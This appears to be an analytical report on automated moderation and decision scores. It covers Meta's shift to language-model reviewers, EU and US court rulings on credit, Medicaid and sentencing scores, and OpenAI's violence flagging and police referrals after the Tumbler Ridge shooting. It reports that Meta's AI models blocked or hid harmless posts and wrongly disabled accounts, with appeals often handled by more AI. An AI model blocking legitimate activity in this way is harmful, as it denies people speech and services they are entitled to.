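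*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This finding and Meta's much more reassuring one could both be correct, because Meta's measure leaves out comments that its looser rules now permit, while a campaign group can count them.

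### 2026: language models in place of reviewers

In January 2025 Meta said it had started using large language models to give a "second opinion" on some posts before it acted. By mid-2026 these models had replaced half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. This target refers to tasks rather than staff, although some coverage, including Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, described it as a plan to replace 90% of reviewers. Contractors are nevertheless losing work.

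The models thus went from informing decisions to making them in about a year and a half. This differs from hardening in that Meta's management chose and announced the change. In March, Meta (2026) said that it would deploy the new systems only once they consistently performed better than its existing methods, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. It also said that its Community Standards were not changing as part of the shift.

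Meta argues that the models are better at the job. In its tests, they made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered around 80 languages. Meta ran these tests itself, but the results seem plausible because earlier classifiers were weak on context and human reviewers make many errors.

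Some employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast, that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Other sources said the main aim was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta rejects the criticisms and denies that cost is the motive.

An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A thousand reviewers will misjudge a difficult kind of joke in different ways, and some will get it right, but a single model may misjudge it every time, much as the matching bank did with the Colombian cartoon. According to heise online, the models learned partly from people's past decisions on appeals. With fewer people reviewing posts, Meta will have fewer new human decisions for training and checking the models, unless it pays for them separately.

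*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that language models apply written rules as if they were standards. To lawyers, a speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. A rule settles most questions in advance, while a standard leaves them to whoever applies it. Facebook's written policy on hate speech became more rule-like over the years, at least until 2025. But when a language model enforces that policy, its decisions depend on the context of each post, as a judge's would under a standard. The paper calls the result "rules by the millions", meaning a vast number of tiny rules that nobody wrote and that regulators cannot easily inspect.

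That flexibility could have prevented the removal of the breast cancer post, but it also makes the policy harder for outsiders to examine. A critic could at least ask Meta for a conventional classifier's threshold, whereas much of the policy applied by a language model may depend on how the model interprets its instructions. Replacing one model with another could therefore change the outcome even if the instructions stay the same. Meta has already told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

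In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study of these systems. The Board thinks they could reduce wrongful removals, improve explanations and expose reviewers to less disturbing material, but it worries about bias, invented facts and missed sarcasm. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and has asked the public when such a system should pass a post to a person.

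### Wrongly disabled accounts

Losing an account is a much heavier penalty than losing a post. In the first half of 2025, Meta terminated 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU, 97% of them automatically. Nearly all the terminations were for "account integrity", presumably mostly fake accounts. Users filed 3.8 million appeals, and Meta restored 861,537 accounts, which is less than 1% of the terminations but 23% of the appeals. Meta cautions that not every restoration corrects an error and that not every error leads to a restoration. Even so, hundreds of thousands of people in the EU probably lost an account wrongly in those six months, and they had no access to any Facebook service while they appealed.

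In March 2026 Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, and gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example. Four months later, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. This may be compatible with Meta's promise, since a person can play a key role by designing the appeals system without ever reading an appeal. Meta says the Oversight Board has agreed to review how Meta disables accounts, which the Board had not done in its first five years.

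### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post or suspend an account. Platforms also send these statements to a public database. Each statement must disclose any use of automation in the decision, but it need not include the classifier's score or the threshold. Meta could therefore lower a threshold without changing the wording of its statements.

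The Act also requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, and the largest platforms must break these down by language. Meta reports how often it later restores something that its software acted on. For Facebook and Instagram together, the rate was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. For ordinary posts on Facebook it was higher in every EU language:

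| Language | Share of automated actions that Meta later reversed |
|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| English | 10.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

The combined figure is presumably lower because it covers more than ordinary posts. The differences between languages could mean that the classifiers work worse in Italian than in Romanian, or that Italians appeal more often. Reversal rates can't show which, because they exclude mistakes that nobody appeals. Re-examining a random sample, as Meta does for its global precision figure, would show whether accuracy differs if the company published the results by language.

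The Act requires human involvement only in appeals, where qualified staff must supervise decisions and a platform may not rely on automated means alone. If a user in the EU had posted the Al-Shifa video, Meta could not lawfully have rejected the appeal on a classifier score alone. The AI-only appeals that Constantin describes would break the same rule in the EU. Meta says it employs people to meet this duty. It also reports a median time of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint on Facebook or Instagram. That is fast, but like ICE's detention forms in New York, the figure is little evidence of how carefully anyone considered the case.

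The Act also covers how users report illegal posts. In November 2026, Meta settled a case over this and avoided a fine by agreeing to let EU users report such posts in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). The settlement makes posts easier to report, but does not change the scores at which Meta's software removes them.

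## Court rulings on when a score counts as a decision or a rule

Decisions and rules carry legal safeguards, such as a right to challenge the outcome or a duty to consult the public, and advice usually carries far fewer. An office that describes its score as advice is therefore taking a legal position. The EU's Court of Justice and the supreme courts of Arkansas and Wisconsin have each had to examine whether a score was only advice, and they relied on different evidence.

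### SCHUFA and the credit score that decides

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

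Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the lender alone had made a decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that scoring by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was automated profiling. On the score's effect, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

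The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German scoring statute provided the authorisation. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it did, but the CJEU itself did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law.

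### What evidence shows that a recipient "draws strongly" on a score

The CJEU gave no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding by the referring court. Another court with different evidence about its local banks could reach the opposite result.

Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with insufficient scores. That is surely "almost all cases". But if the bank would have refused 900 of those 970 anyway because of their income and existing debts, the score changed only 70 outcomes. The Wiesbaden court's wording (a low score "leads" to refusal) suggests that the score has to cause the refusals, but the CJEU did not ask for proof of that.

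The best evidence would come from inside the bank. Software that rejects every application below a cut-off would settle the matter. If staff can make exceptions, a court could look at how often they do and whether a manager must approve. It could also compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as Albright did with bail defendants in Kentucky.

Neither of the American agencies described earlier is subject to the GDPR, but their records show how the test might work. ICE officers were drawing strongly on the tool's recommendations to detain, since they overrode almost none of them. Allegheny County's staff probably were not drawing strongly on automatic recommendations to investigate, since they rejected about two in five. ICE officers also rejected most recommendations to release people, so a score can be decisive in one direction only. The finding about German banks was likewise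 limited to low scores.

Under the ruling, the same score could be a decision at one bank and only advice at another, and the company that sells it may not know which. If a bank's loan officers gradually stopped making exceptions, SCHUFA's legal position would change even though its software had not. The CJEU's argument about a gap in legal protection is weaker where a single institution calculates and uses the score, because the person affected then knows whom to ask.

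### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

SCHUFA left open how much a company has to explain. That question arose when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic commentary. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

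In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by Datenschutz-Notizen, a German privacy blog. The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)).

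The words "actually applied" matter when a score has hardened into a rule. A company that in practice refuses everyone below a certain number could not satisfy them by describing the score as one factor among many. CK's case also shows why the score alone is a poor explanation, since she could not have worked out from a good score why the operator turned her down.

### *Ledgerwood* and the algorithm that replaced nurses' judgement

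For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home the state's Medicaid programme would give people with severe disabilities. They commonly awarded up to 56 hours a week. In 2016 the Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm, Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which sorted people into tiers with a fixed number of hours each. The algorithm measured need rather than risk, but it worked like a score with a binding threshold because nurses could no longer adjust the result.

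The people who sued said their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Some went without food or stayed in soiled clothing. They argued that Arkansas law requires an agency to give public notice and take comments before it adopts a rule, and that the department's published notice had not mentioned RUGs. This argument did not require them to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate. The department replied that it had substantially complied and that beneficiaries knew about the change, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

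In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on the notice claim and upheld a temporary order in their favor. That order protected only the named plaintiffs, according to the court's later opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The broader ruling came from the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, who in May 2018 barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had "properly promulgated" the rule. Griffen called the algorithm a clear departure from nurse assessment, with "general applicability and future effect", which are standard marks of a rule as opposed to a decision about one person.

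Three days later the department presented an emergency rule, which required no public notice and contained the same algorithm. Griffen called this a "manufactured emergency" and held the department in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two in April 2019, because the order had required only a "properly promulgated" rule and the emergency procedure was a lawful way to promulgate one. Chief Justice Kemp, dissenting in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), noted that the official who signed the justification had testified that she knew of no facts showing an imminent danger to the public.

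The department then held five public hearings and adopted the algorithm again, as a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The hearings may still have had some effect. After complaints from the public, two legislative committees recommended rejecting the rule, and one lawmaker said RUGs was "not the system we want" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). The department moved to a different method in January 2019, but beneficiaries did not clearly gain from the change. Legal Aid of Arkansas soon heard from about 30 people whom the department had removed from the programme under the new assessment.

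The state might not have been able to go back to relying on nurses' judgement. A federal Medicaid official wrote in an email filed in court that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). The agency, which helps pay for the programme, was pushing the state towards a fixed formula, while European law treated human judgement as a safeguard.

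A separate federal case against the department shows that publishing a rule does not fully protect the people it affects. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, according to Justia, a beneficiary named Jacobs won on the claim that notice was inadequate but lost on the claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards.

### *Loomis* and the sentencing score with a warning attached

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. He scored high on all three of its scales.

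The report warned against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still cited them as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences added up to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

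Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing denied him due process because he could not check the accuracy of its secret formula, the score was based on the behaviour of a group, and it took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as his number of previous arrests. Checking them would expose a wrong answer, but not a badly chosen weight in the formula. Under the later Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a credit agency would have to explain more about a score used for a phone contract than COMPAS's developer had to explain about the score used in Loomis's sentencing.

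The justices allowed courts to consider the score if it is not "the determinative factor" in whether someone can safely stay in the community. They accepted that the score was not determinative in this case, because the judge cited independent reasons and later said the sentence would have been the same without it.

But "determinative" can mean either the only or main reason for a decision, or any reason that changed the outcome. A judge might informally add up points and refuse probation at 10 or more, counting 5 for the crime, 4 for the defendant's history and 2 for the risk score. The score adds the fewest points, but without it the total is 9 and the defendant gets probation. The judge has followed *Loomis* under the first meaning but violated it under the second. The first meaning is easier to apply, because a score that is never allowed to change an outcome has little use at sentencing,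 but it lets scores decide close cases.

### Whether the warnings change behaviour

*Loomis* requires any sentencing report that includes COMPAS to carry four cautions:

- the developer has kept the method secret
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need regular monitoring and adjustment as populations change

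There are good reasons to doubt that these warnings have much effect. Loomis's own report carried a more direct warning, but the judge still used the score to rule out probation. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, said after the ruling that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal (Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*).

The cautions also give judges no guidance on how to act on their doubts. A judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants cannot tell whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7, a 5 or still an 8. The opinion cited conflicting findings from two studies done for California's prison system. A 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study found it reliable. One caution was that no study of Wisconsin defendants existed,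 and such a study would have helped judges more than the caution did.

If judges follow scores to avoid blame, as Albright's theory suggests, a warning could work differently, by giving a judge who departs from a high score a justification to cite if the defendant reoffends. Comparing sentences for defendants on either side of a COMPAS risk-level cutoff, before and after July 2016, would help show whether the warnings had either effect.

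### How the tests treat the same office

These rulings could apply differently to an office whose staff may override a score but follow it 97% of the time. Under SCHUFA's test, which depends on how much the score influences the outcome, a score bought from an outside company would probably count as a decision. The Arkansas test depends on whether the score is binding, so the office could argue that it has no rule because its staff, unlike the nurses, kept their discretion. A court willing to infer a policy from the pattern of decisions, as Judge Hellerstein did with ICE in New York, might reject that argument. Under *Loomis*, the office may use the score if its staff give other reasons for their decisions.

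Checking for formal discretion is the weakest of these tests, because a score can harden into policy even when no one has lost the right to override it. The best test is how much the score influences the outcome, but this requires data that usually only the institution holds. The rulings also differ in their remedies, since SCHUFA helps an individual obtain an explanation, while *Ledgerwood* gives the public a say before a formula takes effect.

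### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an institution can't avoid it just by having an employee approve each result. Human oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Allegheny's supervisors would probably qualify, since they can read a family's history and often overrule the tool. ICE's officers are a harder case because, although they could formally recommend release, their supervisors overruled more of those recommendations after the 2017 software change.

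The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which resembles the question in SCHUFA of how much a score influenced the decision. SCHUFA does not bind British courts because it was decided after Brexit. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what qualifies.

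It also makes the answer less important. British organisations may now generally take significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR to list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The amendment would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide whether the person who signs off on a score has any real part in the decision.

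## OpenAI's violence flags and referrals to the police

OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user is planning violence, and its employees decide whether to tell the police. In the best-known case, the software flagged a person who went on to kill eight people, and some of the employees who read her chats wanted to report her. OpenAI did not, because it judged that the chats did not meet its criteria for a referral. The company has since loosened those criteria.

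### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes a process with five stages:

1. Software analyses what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and programs that match files against known material.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding chat and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
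3. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the person from using others. The user can appeal.
4. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

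The process has two thresholds. The detection threshold is a software setting that determines which conversations staff read. The referral threshold is a test that staff apply to decide which conversations to refer to the police. Staff can overrule the software's flags, but they are unlikely to see conversations it doesn't flag, so the software effectively determines the outcome for those. OpenAI does not disclose the detection threshold, the number of conversations it flags or the structured criteria.

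OpenAI also has milder options than calling the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, it may alert the parent to signs of acute distress. In April it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive similar alerts.

### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and reviewers looked at it. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. According to The Next Web (2026), some of them recommended it and the company's leaders decided against it, but in Fortune's summary (2026) the employees themselves decided not to. OpenAI banned the account and told no one outside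 the company.

A spokesperson later said that the chats had not shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), used slightly different wording in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before taking her own life. The Next Web reported that 27 people were wounded.

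The next day, a representative of the provincial government met OpenAI, as arranged weeks before, to discuss a possible Canadian office. According to a provincial statement quoted by Global News, the company did not tell anyone in the government that it might have evidence about the shooting. On 12 February it asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had approached them after the attack. About ten days after the shooting, the press reported the earlier flag. After the police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

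In June 2025, the software flagged the account and people reviewed it, but the case did not go to the police because it did not meet the test for referral. A lower detection threshold would have sent the reviewers more conversations without changing what they did with this one.

It is much less certain that a referral would have prevented the attack. Van Rootselaar already had a history of mental-health contacts with police, according to AM 590 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. Officers who knew her might have taken a warning more seriously, or they might have spoken to her and left, as police often do when nobody has committed a crime. The chats remain secret, so outsiders can't judge how close OpenAI's decision not to alert police was.

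### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI and warned that they would regulate it if it didn't change, according to Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. In a letter on 26 February, two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible" because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

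In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically assess the thresholds at which the software detects possible violence. The last promise does not commit OpenAI to lowering or disclosing the thresholds.

Some of this began before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts on the referral criteria had begun "several months ago", which must mean before 10 February. Gizmodo described an earlier account of the company's monitoring, which came amid press coverage of other violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. If the looser criteria were already in force by the start of 2026, OpenAI might have referred this account to the police in time had it reviewed the accounts it had banned for violence. The letter does not mention such a review.

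The wording of OpenAI's test has barely changed. Both versions use "credible" and "imminent", yet the same chats fail the old test and pass the new one. Meta can similarly move its removal thresholds without rewriting the underlying rule. OpenAI also replaced something like a checklist with a looser standard, which suits cases where the user is vague but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether reviewers treat similar users alike.

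Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI's account of the process, published a few days later, did not mention Tumbler Ridge, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or more than two a day. Six weeks earlier, BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) had described reports by AI companies to the police as apparently rare.

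The figure is hard to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier quarter to compare it with, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI also didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. The new criteria may have had a large effect if the company made 50 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, but probably had a small one if it made 180. Neither comparison would show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

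OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and supports this with links to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo.

The farmer, who is 36, exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months. Police say he was planning to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Local police arrested him on 19 June, three days after the case reached them, because they believed he meant to kill the boy before the 20th. Officers at his property found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, which they said might point to suicidal intent. The head of the state's cybercrime unit said that what they found corroborated everything OpenAI had provided.

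The man denies intending to harm his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and took no step towards carrying anything out. Brazilian law does not normally treat planning alone as a crime. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody because the investigation had run late, but he had not been cleared. As of mid-September prosecutors had not charged him, but he was wearing an electronic tag and could not contact his son or the boy's mother. Police were still checking his phone for evidence that he had approached a hitman, as he had apparently told ChatGPT.

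OpenAI counts this case as a success, and it may well be one, but it would look much the same if the man had never meant any of it. The bottles and the rope are consistent with a plan for suicide, but they are little evidence that he meant to harm his son. According to Rijo, the lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not see whether the chatbot had prompted any of the worst messages. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the need to examine the whole conversation.

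A clearer case comes from Florida, and may be the one OpenAI linked to. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details about places she often went. Police arrested him after OpenAI's report, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The case is good evidence for having referrals, but it is weak evidence for the looser criteria because he had named a target and a deadline, so OpenAI might have reported him under the stricter test too.

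Other companies also make such reports. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge over violent ideas she shared with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. It says the report will include "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work, but has not committed to publishing error rates. OpenAI already publishes the number of emergency requests for user data it receives from government agencies. It reported ten for the second half of 2025 and said it had disclosed data in response to one. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 for the first half of 2026, but does not give the number of cases in which the company volunteered information about violence.

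OpenAI is also starting to use the flags in ways that don't involve the police. When someone's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously on subjects that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI is also developing automated ways to step in earlier, such as ending a chat in which the user keeps returning to violence. A mistaken flag used in these ways would harm a user much less than a police visit, but the user might never learn of it and a person might never review it.

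### The lawsuits

In March 2026, the mother of a 12-year-old girl whom Van Rootselaar shot three times filed the first family lawsuit against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. She alleges that ChatGPT provided "information, guidance and assistance" for such an attack, according to The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge MP backs mother’s lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Seven families filed suits in San Francisco in late April, on behalf of five people who died and two who survived.

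British Columbia announced its own suit in July and filed it in September, in the federal court in San Francisco. The suit focuses on the failure to warn. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. It argues in the filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that no court has tested these allegations. The claim that a call could have prevented the tragedy is the hardest to prove, given what the police already knew.

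OpenAI has refused to give British Columbia the chat logs. It has also asked the court to dismiss dozens of the related claims, arguing that they should be heard in the province, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, responds that OpenAI decided in California not to report.

The two theories of liability would give OpenAI different incentives. If it is liable because ChatGPT helped an attacker, its best protection is to make the model refuse more requests. If it is liable because it failed to report what it knew, it can protect itself by reporting more people or by monitoring less closely. A court that wanted to encourage careful monitoring would have to avoid rewarding companies that don't monitor at all.

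### How one visible miss moves a threshold

After a mass shooting, reporters and lawyers can find out that OpenAI had banned the killer's account. False alarms rarely attract such attention, because the person the police visited may not know why they came, and will seldom want to tell a newspaper what they had typed into ChatGPT.

In a hypothetical example, reviewers read 20,000 flagged accounts in one year, and 10 of those belong to people who will attack someone unless the police stop them.

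| Referral test | Accounts referred | Future attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Future attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 4 | 96 | 6 |
| Looser | 800 | 7 | 793 | 3 |

The looser test sends the police to three more attackers and 697 more harmless people. If the police stop every attacker they hear about, the looser test is better only if missing an attacker is more than about 232 times as bad as referring someone harmless (697 divided by 3). If they stop half, missing an attacker must be more than about 465 times as bad. Many people would accept either ratio if a referral meant a short talk with an officer and a missed attacker meant a school shooting, but fewer would if a referral usually meant 54 days in custody. OpenAI alone cannot settle which test is better, because it doesn't control what the police do with its reports.

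The company's own interests also affect how many false alarms it accepts. Missing an attacker can lead to lawsuits and public apologies, while most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the person wrongly flagged. A company that bears only a tenth of that harm will accept ten times as many false alarms for each attacker it catches as one that bears all of it.

Publicity about the internal debate adds to the pressure. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, decision-makers face an extra penalty for wrongly rejecting a recommendation to act. That penalty also applies here, although the alleged recommendation came from staff rather than software. An OpenAI manager who overrules reviewers now knows that a government may cite the decision in court. Managers will probably approve more of these recommendations, even when they disagree with them.

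None of this proves that the new criteria are too loose. OpenAI may have referred too few accounts before February 2026, since most missed threats also go unnoticed until someone connects an attack to an account. The Tumbler Ridge case showed that the old criteria could miss a killer, but not how many other accounts looked just like hers or what became of the people who used them. O'Leary's assurance that the new criteria would catch her account is weak evidence that they work well, since any sufficiently loose criteria would catch it.

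Even OpenAI would find it hard to collect better evidence. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, it is hard to tell whether the visit prevented one or there was never going to be one. This is a version of the selective labels problem that affects child-protection scores.

### The case for earlier referral and the objections to it

Apart from the scale of the harm, the best argument for referring people earlier is that the police know things OpenAI does not. They may have been to the house before, or know whether anyone there owns a gun. A vague remark that means little to a reviewer in San Francisco could mean a great deal to them. Under a test that requires a target, a method and a date, the company must be nearly certain that a threat is real before it consults the people best placed to find out.

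A ban on its own also does little to protect anyone. The user learns that OpenAI has noticed, and the company loses its only way of seeing what that person is thinking. The user can also open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

Privacy is the main objection. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the problem as weighing public safety against surveillance by companies as well as by governments. Employees read the private conversations of everyone whose account the software flags, including the many people they then judge harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, or because they are angry or afraid.

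Some of those people may be looking for help. The Brazilian farmer wrote in one message that he wanted to know where his desire to kill people came from. He also wrote that he liked seeing others suffer, so it is understandable that someone reported him. But a person who only wanted to ask where such a desire came from might tell nobody if they feared the police would read the question.

People whom OpenAI refers to the police also have less protection than people it bans, because the company describes an appeal against a ban but none against a referral. The risk of warning a suspect in advance is no reason to keep a harmless person from finding out afterwards.

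OpenAI currently decides for itself when to refer a user to the police. The B.C. government (2026) has asked for Canada-wide standards for all AI companies, with "clear reporting thresholds" for credible risks. A legal threshold would have gone through public debate and would apply equally to all companies, whether or not they had just been in the news. But it could bring back the problem with the old test, because a threshold clear enough to enforce would probably depend on details that a dangerous user may leave out.

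### Child-abuse material

OpenAI has much less choice about reporting child sexual abuse material. US federal law requires online companies that learn of apparent material of this kind to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that runs a national reporting hub called the CyberTipline. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, a monthly rate roughly 300 times that of its violence referrals in the third quarter.

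The duty still leaves companies some discretion. The law requires them to report what they find but not to look for it, so the detection threshold affects how much reaches the authorities. But a company can't debate an abusive image internally and then decide not to report it.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a new image classifier, which it estimated would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives results from companies that tried it. At one, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures are not comparable, because a ban is a different outcome from a reviewer's confirmation and the second company may have also counted less confident flags.

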